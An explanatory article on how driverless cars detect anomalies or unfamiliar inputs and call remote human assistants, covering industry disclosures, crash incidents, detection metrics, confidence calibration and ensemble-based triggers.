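# Anomaly and out-of-distribution detection as triggers for remote human help in driverless vehicles

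## How a driverless car asks a remote human for help

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human driver, steers, brakes and interprets the traffic. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run robotaxis in American cities, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. All four employ people in remote centers who can help when a vehicle meets something odd, such as an unusual lane closure or a dead traffic light.

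Before a human can help, a system must detect that the vehicle needs it. Much of the research treats this as anomaly detection, in which software scores how unusual a scene is or how unreliable the driving system's output looks, and a high score can trigger a call to a human. One branch, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, looks for inputs unlike a model's training data. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman describes a trade-off between calling more often than necessary, which ties up staff and may delay trips, and failing to call when help is needed, which may leave the car to do something dangerous on its own.

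### The driving pipeline and its monitor

Driving software usually works as a chain. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides this chain into sensing, planning and acting. Cameras and lidar (laser ranging) feed a perception module, which locates the car and lists the objects around it. A prediction module estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a behavior, such as waiting or overtaking, finds a collision-free path and sets the car's speed along it. Finally, a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

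A runtime monitor is a component that checks this chain during operation and outputs a score for abnormality or unreliability. It can attach at several points. One design compares the camera image with the training data, while another uses the perception model's confidence in its detections or the activity inside the neural network. Further along, a monitor can check whether earlier predictions came true or how poor the planner's best option is. Placement matters because errors pass down the chain. If perception classifies a mattress on the road as bare asphalt, the planner's output will look normal, and a monitor that checks only that output will miss the error.

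### Assistance, driving and watching

The standard terms come from SAE J3016, a taxonomy of driving automation quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). In remote assistance, which is event-driven, a distant human gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, the distant human performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering and braking.

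Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the human's input enters the vehicle's control chain, regardless of the equipment the human uses. Input is assistance if the vehicle processes it in its sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controller or the actuators. In their example, a vehicle has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and a remote operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show that the vehicle could drive straight over it. This counts as assistance if the software treats those movements only as a hint about the object.

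Both arrangements differ from having a human watch the car all the time and step in when they notice trouble. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) distinguish reactive assistance, which the vehicle requests, from proactive assistance, which a monitoring human starts. They prefer reactive assistance, as does Waymo. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and with about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, they hardly could. The car must therefore detect almost all trouble itself.

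Operators differ in how much control they allow remote staff beyond giving advice. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven of them. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla replied that it permits remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo replied that it has a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but that nobody had used the tool outside training.

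If no help comes, the vehicle falls back to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot or should not continue its trip. For example, an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would pull off the freeway. But stopping can also be dangerous. Brettin and colleagues cite their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, braking this way could be unsafe.

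### One request from start to finish

Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response* uses a construction site as its example. A car approaches cones in an unusual arrangement that could mean a lane shift or a closure. The automated driving system (ADS) asks a remote agent which lane the cones close. Before answering, the agent can watch live feeds from the exterior cameras, rewind them to see how the scene developed, and look at a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected around the car. In harder cases, the agent can draw a path for the car to consider or ask it to use a particular lane.

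The ADS treats the answer as information that it may use or reject. One of Waymo's videos shows a car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car also keeps reassessing the scene while it waits for an answer, since the obstruction may go away. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the average wait for advice as a matter of seconds, but the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

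According to the same letter, a car may ask an agent to check whether the cabin is empty or clean, or to suggest a way around an obstacle. The system passes each request to an agent with the right certification. Because the requests vary so much, a raw count would be a poor measure of how often a car was in difficulty on the road.

Other companies order the steps differently. According to Motional's letter, its cars typically come to a safe stop first and then send the agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. When it is time to carry out the plan, the ADS checks its surroundings again and will not proceed if, say, an object has appeared in the path.

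A request for help can go wrong even when the car makes it at the right moment. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash. These are preliminary findings from the US accident investigator, NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). All seven companies had given assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt those assurances. A better anomaly detector would have changed nothing, because the car had already stopped and asked the right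 question.

### What sets off a request

The ADS may call a human when a monitor's score crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm, but a request for help can also have other origins. Shi and colleagues list an unsure object detection among the events that lead to assistance. The operators' wording is compatible with this. In their letters, Nuro describes vehicles that encounter "uncertainty or unusual situations", and Waymo describes ambiguous situations. The operators don't mention a score, a threshold or a detection model in any of the letters, so it is a fairly weak inference that any of these fleets uses an OOD detector to trigger calls for help.

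A planner can also have no acceptable path even when the perception system has interpreted the scene correctly. For example, a van may block the lane when the only way around it crosses a solid line that the software is not allowed to cross. May Mobility's letter fits this pattern, since the company's agents suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behavior. *Teleoperation for exception handling*, a patent by Pedersen (2021), covers a related method in which the vehicle estimates the risk of resolving an obstruction alone and, if the risk exceeds a threshold, stops and calls an operator. At Motional, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and the share fell to about 6% after improvements in lane changing and other avoidance maneuvers. If better maneuvering removed those calls, many of them probably came from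 cars that had perceived the obstacle but had no permitted way past it.

Fixed rules can trigger a request without any score, because the designers list the situations in which the car should check with a human. *Remote Assistance for Autonomous Vehicles in Predetermined Situations* (2017), a European patent publication, describes such requests. The closest thing to evidence from an operator is Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), written after a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check", a precaution that dates from Waymo's early deployment. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the spike in checks caused a backlog. Since the checks are only occasional, some further condition presumably decides which dark signals prompt one,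 but Waymo has not disclosed it.

A car can also call for help when a timer runs out. Google's engineers Herbach and Fairfield (2015) describe this method in *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition*, a patent filed in 2013. The vehicle checks that its speed is at or below a threshold, set between zero and three meters per second, and that it has detected no traffic signal or stop sign to explain this. It then identifies a cause, such as a pedestrian or another vehicle, and starts a timer whose length depends on that cause. If the same cause is still holding the car back when the timer runs out, the car sends a call for assistance. A timeout can catch problems that no designer foresaw if they stop the car, but not if the car misjudges a dangerous situation as safe and keeps driving.

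The trigger can also come from outside the car. *System and methods for automatic generation of remote assistance sessions* (2023), another patent, uses data from human drivers' phones. If drivers slow down or stop where traffic normally flows, a server draws a boundary around the place and stores a confidence value that there is an anomaly there. When a driverless car crosses the boundary and the confidence is high enough, the server opens an assistance session without a request from the car. Later cars can raise the confidence by confirming the anomaly or lower it by failing to find it.

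Operators have not made public how they weigh these triggers against one another. All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in, and Waymo treats that figure and its specific system boundaries as confidential. Patents disclose some methods, but none of the patents described here shows that a car on the road today uses its method.

### Counting alarms, misses and false alarms

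An alarm and a request are separate events. The ADS may respond to an alarm by slowing down without calling anyone, and a timeout can trigger a request without an alarm. Researchers who study monitors mostly score the alarms, using a few measures. To illustrate these measures, this section uses an invented example of 10,000 ten-second windows of driving, 20 of which contain a scene where the car needs help.

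| | Help needed | No help needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 499 (false alarms) | 518 |
| No alarm | 1 (miss) | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of cases needing an alarm that raise one, which here is 19 of 20, or 95%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which is 499 of 9,980, or 5% per window. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 19 of 518, or about one in 27 (3.7%). Precision is low despite the monitor's good results on the first two measures because harmless windows outnumber the others by 499 to 1. The 10,000 windows cover roughly 28 hours of driving, so a false-alarm rate of 5% per window means about 18 false alarms an hour.

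All these numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. FPR95 compares detectors at the threshold where each catches 95% of the anomalies. It is the false-alarm rate at that threshold, which is 5% in this example. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Neither measure reflects how rare anomalies are. With ten times as many harmless windows of the same kind, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but precision would drop to about 0.4%.

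Such a table is hard to fill in for a real fleet. A log of requests omits the cases where a car should have asked for help but did not, so recall cannot be calculated from the log alone. The columns are also uncertain, because definitions of when a car needs help differ. Waymo's cars contact an agent when more context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", and they usually resolve the question themselves before the agent answers. Many of these requests would be false alarms under J3016's wording, which refers to a situation the ADS cannot manage, but Waymo describes them as intended behavior.

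## Novelty, uncertainty, failure and the need for help are different things

Whether an alarm counts as false depends on what the monitor's designers wanted it to detect. They could be looking for any of four properties:

- An input is *novel* if it is unlike the training data. More exactly, it does not come from the probability distribution that produced that data, which is what out-of-distribution (OOD) means.
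- An output is *uncertain* if the model has low confidence in it, for example because it gives "plastic bag" and "rock" nearly equal probabilities.
- The system will *fail* if the car as a whole, without help, would do something unsafe or illegal, or would get stuck although a safe way forward exists.
- The car *needs help* if asking a remote human would, on average, lead to a better outcome than not asking, after allowing for the wait and for wrong answers.

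Novelty depends on the data, while uncertainty depends on the particular model. Failure depends on the whole car, so a better planner can prevent it without making the scene less novel. The need for help also depends on the remote center. If its agents take a minute to answer, they can't help with a problem that the car must solve in two seconds.

### Fog and unknown objects

Novelty has two main forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. A pedestrian in fog is paler and blurrier but still a pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) expresses this as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs x, while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input, remains constant. The other form is semantic shift, a term that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods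 Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses for objects from classes that the model has never seen, so it has no correct label to give. For a detector that knows only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, a sofa on the freeway would be an example.

A remote agent can probably help more with the sofa than with the fog. The agent can recognize the sofa and suggest a way around it, but in fog the agent sees much the same gray picture as the car. A monitor that reacts to fog could also stay in alarm for the whole trip. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a car will likely meet only one kind of weather on a given trip, although its training data mixed many.

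There is no sharp point at which a degraded image becomes novel. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps. An image classifier labeled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% after the first step, 55.2% after the second and 37.9% after the third. A monitor that rejects all the images from the first step discards about four correct labels for every wrong one it stops.

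### Five hard cases

The table applies the four properties to five scenes. The answers are judgments, and several of them depend on the design of the car.

| Scene | Novel input? | Uncertain output? | Failure without help? | Would a remote human help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying in the road | Often | Possibly, but a missed person gets no score | Yes, if the car drives on | Yes, if the car stops and waits |
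| Truck carrying traffic lights | The combination is, the parts are not | Not necessarily | Yes, if the planner obeys the lights | Yes, if there is time |
| Pedestrian in a harmless costume | Yes | Possibly | No, if the car gives way anyway | No |
| Dark traffic signal whose rule the car knows | Rare but familiar | Little | No | Seldom |
| Familiar car that the detector misses | No | No | Yes, if it is in the way | Rarely, since nothing prompts a call |

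A person lying in the road is novel mainly because of how researchers have built their datasets. In *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, Barua and Hitosugi (2026) note that standard pedestrian benchmarks largely lack non-upright postures. They also cite Japanese police records in which 33% of collisions with people lying on the road were fatal, more than double the rate for upright pedestrians. Their 21.4% nighttime detection rate for standard driver assistance is less useful here because it is a single-camera baseline in a simulation study, and many robotaxis carry more sensors.

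Remote help can also come too late for a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the robotaxi ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car began moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the car never recognized that someone was trapped. It stopped early only because it detected wheel slip. A remote agent could have made a difference if the car had stayed where it was, and Koopman argues that it should have needed at least an override from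 the remote center before moving again.

The truck is a real case too. A Tesla following a truck that carried switched-off traffic lights displayed a stream of lights passing through the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, an unusual combination of individually familiar things. The objects are traffic lights, so the detections are arguably correct, and even a perception model with perfect uncertainty estimates might not flag them. The researchers rebuilt the scene in a driving simulator, along with billboards showing stop signs, and in every such case their car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway. Their simple planner obeys every sign and light it detects, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial robotaxi would make the mistake. *Real-Time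 Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) later used trucks carrying traffic lights to test a faster detector.

Hodge and colleagues describe a robotics example similar to the costume, in which a ground robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Neural networks often become very uncertain under a black ceiling, even though its color is irrelevant to the task. A dark traffic signal is even easier to handle if the software has the right rule, as Waymo's does.

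Failures on ordinary objects are the hardest for a novelty monitor to catch, because the objects aren't novel. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors miss people when different joints are hidden. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and for ankles, knees and hips the average increase was about 21 percentage points at one threshold. People standing behind parked cars are a common sight in cities. If the detector returns no box for such a person, there is also no confidence score to indicate uncertainty.

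### No property implies the next

A novel input does not always make a model uncertain. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks, which may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features the model uses to distinguish them. They also tested scores based on the outputs of 14 image classifiers. Thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

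Familiar inputs can make a model uncertain, too. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, so more than one label may be right. Classifiers were much less sure about these photographs than about other familiar images. This uncertainty is largely aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the input and more training data would not remove it. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

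Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, is also different from novelty, although it seems a better match. With unlimited familiar data, a model would become certain of its parameters and have no epistemic uncertainty, but unfamiliar objects would still exist.

Uncertainty also does not imply failure. A detector may assign similar probabilities to "van" and "truck", but the planner may leave the same gap for either. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point with a delivery drone, which is less likely to collide with something if it misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species than if it misses a nearby tree.

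A car can be too close to failure for a remote human to prevent it, as when a crash is half a second away. It can also benefit from help when it isn't about to fail. For example, a remote agent who knows that a road ahead is closed might save the car a detour.

### The case for novelty as a trigger

Many papers on OOD detection start from the danger of unfamiliar inputs. To get from there to a call for remote help takes four premises:

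1. Models are unreliable on data unlike their training data.
2. A detector can find such data while the car is driving.
3. If the data is unfamiliar, the car is likely to fail.
4. A remote human can help in time.

If all four hold, a novelty alarm is a good reason to call someone.

The claim that models are unreliable on novel inputs is the safest of these claims, if it is read as a tendency. The brightened photographs are consistent with it, and a classifier that must choose among known classes will misclassify an object from a new class. How much performance drops depends on the kind of novelty.

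It is more doubtful that a detector can find unfamiliar data. A classifier is trained to learn the features that separate its own classes, not those that would distinguish an unfamiliar object from all of them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance from the training data separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when its training examples resembled what turned up later, and Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where the unfamiliar thing is different each time. These tests used photographs, though, and a car has other evidence, such as lidar, which can show that something solid is in the lane even if no model can identify it.

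The assumption that a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs has drawn the most direct criticism. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS). They argue that a monitor should detect OMS inputs, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. Even a perfect OOD detector would raise needless alarms on novel inputs that the model handles correctly and miss familiar inputs that it gets wrong.

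To measure the gap, the study paired three standard image datasets with novel images, degraded images and images altered on purpose to fool a network. With two network designs, this made 54 test scenarios. Because the OOD images were known, the study could simulate a flawless OOD detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even with novel objects, the case that suits such a detector best, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It did worse on the degraded and altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on detecting novel inputs or errors.

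The 7% probably understates the problem for a fleet, because it depends on the mix of images. If a classifier labels 93.7% of 10,000 familiar images correctly, it makes 630 errors. If it is also given 10,000 novel images and gets them all wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 novel images, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Street driving is mostly familiar scenes, so it should be closer to the second case, although a real perception system will have different error rates.

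An error by one model is not the same as a failure of the car. Just before the impact in San Francisco, the Cruise car had trouble classifying the pedestrian. It still braked, though too late, because it had detected occupied space ahead, which did not require the right label. Because the effect of one wrong prediction varies with the situation, Sinha and colleagues argue that a monitor should use information from the whole driving system to judge whether the system's decisions will be poor. They also treat novelty and competence as separate questions, since a model may do badly on rare inputs even when the world has not changed since training. In the example of the truck with the traffic lights, by contrast, every component may be right and the car still fails by stopping on the freeway.

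Hodge and colleagues found the same confusion in their review of the field, where some papers report how well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar data as if that measured how safely the system will operate. They note that an autonomous system can handle an unknown situation safely, but that its developers cannot guarantee this in advance.

Even an agent who answers within seconds may be too late to help a moving car, which covers about 56 meters in five seconds at 25 mph. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose some action, even while its monitor is in alarm, so designers have to develop the monitor and the fallback together. For a robotaxi, the alarm would first have to make the car slow down or stop somewhere safe. The agent's advice can then help get it moving again.

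### What novelty is still good for

The best reply to these objections is that developers often have no failures to learn from. A monitor that predicts failure directly may need examples, and a well-built car provides few. Sinha and colleagues expect system failures to be extremely rare even when individual learned components often make errors. Developers also could not have collected examples of events they never imagined. But familiar data is plentiful, and a monitor can use it to learn what normal looks like.

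Guérin and colleagues do not really dispute this. All the monitors they tested learn from the classifier's training data without any examples of unsafe inputs, and many come from OOD research. They object to scoring these monitors by how well they detect novel inputs when the goal is to find errors. They also suggest leaving out the training images that the classifier gets wrong, which raised one monitor's average recall from 75% to 77% with precision unchanged at 68%. So although the paper is a good reason to distrust a high score for OOD detection, it does not give much reason to stop learning from normal data.

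Newer work separates the types of monitor by what they observe. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types:

- Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check whether the system is within the conditions it is meant for, such as a permitted area or type of weather.
- OOD monitors look for unfamiliar inputs using only the input data and information about it.
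- OMS monitors look for signs of error in the model's internal activations or its output. They include confidence scores, other estimates of uncertainty, and consistency checks, for example for objects that vanish between frames.

Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" much more broadly, to cover novelty, anomaly and outlier detection. A monitor that compares internal activations with those seen in training is therefore an OOD detector in their review, but an OMS monitor for Dario and colleagues. Neither classification has a separate type for monitors that estimate whether a remote human would help. Hodge and colleagues list a request to a human operator as one possible response to an alert, along with a fallback mode with reduced performance.

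Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught errors in 4.0% to 4.6% of all images, but the OMS monitor wrongly rejected only 6.6% of all images, compared with 15.0% for the OOD monitor. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors and wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images.

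On degraded images, the OOD monitor performed far better than the OMS monitor. It checked only four simple properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Under the heaviest noise, the runway model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the OMS monitor caught about one in seventeen. This supports the reply, since the OMS monitor depends on the same network that the noise disrupts.

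But the OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting every noisy image, including those the model handled correctly. In the thickest fog, where the model was wrong on 29.3% of images, the monitor rejected about 95%. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are relatively rare. Fog is common in San Francisco, however, and a robotaxi company there could use such an alarm to slow its cars or pause service, but could hardly use it to call an agent for each car.

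## Perception confidence as a signal

Perception confidence takes the least extra computation of any signal a monitor can use, because the car already produces it. A perception model outputs a raw score for each class it was trained to recognize, which software converts into a probability. The monitor can treat the highest probability as the model's confidence and raise an alarm when it drops below a threshold.

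### From scores to probabilities

Softmax, the usual way to convert a classifier's scores into probabilities, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a classifier gives an object a score of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for traffic cone. The powers are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of a pedestrian is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

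The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −10, −13 and −14 also give a top probability of 0.94, even if such low scores mean the object resembles none of the three classes. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, so none is left for "none of these".

Confidence can even rise as inputs move further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change linearly with the input. In almost any direction, the last region extends without limit, and the gaps between the scores keep growing with distance. If the scores 4, 1 and 0 grow to 8, 2 and 0, the top softmax probability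 rises from 0.94 to 0.997, and further out it approaches 1. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have upper and lower limits. The theorem is therefore better evidence that softmax does not inherently measure distance from the training data than that a given street scene will fool it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem by adding a class that takes over the probability far from the training data.

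### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points, and the network was mostly overconfident.

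Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. After they chose the temperature on held-out images, the gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrank to 1.3 points.

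Temperature scaling is of limited help to a monitor. With two classes, it never changes which of two objects has the higher confidence, so the monitor could raise the same alarms without scaling by using a different threshold. With more classes, the order can change a little. A calibrated model can also be useless for raising alarms. If it is right 90% of the time and gives every object a confidence of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

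Calibration also holds only for data similar to the data used to set it. Guo and colleagues assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution. The problem persists in newer models. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used clean and corrupted images to compare models that answer questions about driving scenes. Accuracy and the reliability of the models' confidence did not always change together, and no model did consistently well on both.

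### Ensembles and dropout

Unlike the top probability, entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Its formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For the pedestrian above, entropy is 0.40 bits, or 1.08 bits at a temperature of 2. The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits.

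Entropy from a single network still reflects only that network's predictions. An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced ensembles as a way to measure uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble but requires training only one network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too much on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the same image through the network several times, with different parts switched off each time.

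Both methods produce a set of answers, and averaging them loses the information in their spread. The table shows two hypothetical five-member ensembles judging whether an object is a pedestrian, with uncertainty measured in bits.

| Probability from each member | Mean | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.1, 0.85, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

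Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's mean probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. When all five members give 0.6, the image may be ambiguous, as when a distant shape could be a person or a mailbox. As with fog, a remote agent may be no better able than the car to identify it. When the members are fairly sure but contradict one another, the training data probably doesn't determine how to classify this kind of object.

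In practice the split is less clear. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) cites evidence that separately trained networks often compute similar functions, so they can agree on an input that none of them has learned to handle. The spread of their predictions can also follow noise in the data more closely than a lack of data.

### A test on road users from 2020

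Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues compared several of these scores on objects cropped from street images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020). They trained one classifier on four classes from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and another on ten classes from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet, a general photo collection. Besides softmax and Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, they tested cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an object's list of raw scores with the average direction for its predicted class. They also tried an extra training step in which a second network generates borderline images and the classifier learns to give every class the same probability on them.

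The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (precision averaged over all levels of recall) as a percentage, once with familiar objects as the target and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Score | KITTI, familiar | KITTI, unfamiliar | nuScenes, familiar | nuScenes, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.1 | 86.4 | 64.5 | 81.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 54.7 | 82.5 | 55.1 | 78.9 |
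| Cosine similarity | 81.3 | 80.1 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| Softmax, extra training | 79.0 | 94.7 | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| Cosine similarity, extra training | 89.9 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 87.9 |

Dropout did worse than plain softmax in every reported result, despite needing 100 times as many passes. Nitsch and colleagues recommend cosine similarity with the extra training, mainly because it was best at identifying familiar objects. However, softmax with the same training was better on both datasets at identifying unfamiliar objects, which is what an alarm has to do. They suspect that softmax's lead on KITTI is partly an artifact, because the test counted some cars and other road users in ImageNet as unfamiliar.

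One of their examples favors cosine similarity. The classifier had not been trained on Fiakers, the horse-drawn carriages used in Vienna. Even after the extra training, it classified one as a car with high softmax confidence, while the cosine similarity score flagged it as unfamiliar. Both scores flagged a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar on wheels.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its networks are small by current standards, and the ImageNet photographs may have been easier to detect than a strange object on a real road because they differ from street images in framing and style.

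### An undetected object has no score

This test does not show the most serious limit of perception confidence, because every object had already been cut out for the classifier. On the road, a detector has to find the object first. Detectors typically score many candidate boxes and discard those below a cutoff, so a monitor can read confidence scores only for the boxes that remain.

Missing an object can make a frame look safer by raising its average confidence. Suppose a detector finds two cars with confidences of 0.97 and 0.95 and a half-hidden child with 0.40. The average is 0.77. A cutoff of 0.5 removes the child's box and raises the average to 0.96. A monitor could also check the discarded boxes, but that does not help if the network did not respond to the child at all. Better calibration, dropout or a larger ensemble of the same detectors may not help either, because every pass can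 miss the child. Catching such misses requires other evidence, such as lidar or a separate monitor trained on the detector's past errors.

### Disagreement among planners

A monitor can also measure uncertainty later, in the car's choice of path. One approach passes the class probabilities to later stages instead of reducing them to a single label, which makes the car more careful without involving anyone else. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a planner did best over long stretches of simulated driving when its prediction module used these probabilities. A version without them sometimes made faster progress over short stretches, but only because it had failed to identify risks.

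Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, went further and used disagreement among planning models to decide when to ask for help. Their models read lidar data directly, so they do not depend on a list of detected objects. The method has five steps:

1. Train several models to imitate an expert driver, each on a different random resample of the same recordings.
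2. In operation, let every model rate candidate paths by the logarithm of how likely the expert would be to drive them in this scene.
3. Choose a path that leads toward the destination and has either the best average rating or the best worst-case rating.
4. Calculate the variance of the models' ratings for the chosen path.
5. If the variance is above a threshold, ask the expert, drive the expert's path and use it to update the models.

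Suppose three models rate path A at −1, −1 and −9, and all rate path B at −4. Path A has the better average, −3.7, but its variance is 14.2, so choosing it could trigger a request for help. Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses B and the car drives on without a request. The alarm therefore depends on how much the models' ratings differ for the chosen path, and an unfamiliar scene need not trigger it. This tracks the need for help more closely than novelty alone does.

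To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained the models in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts that were not in the training data. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision or a traffic violation. The table compares the two versions of the ensemble, before any expert help, with a single model of the same general type.

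| Task | Single model | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts | 20.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town | 47.1% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

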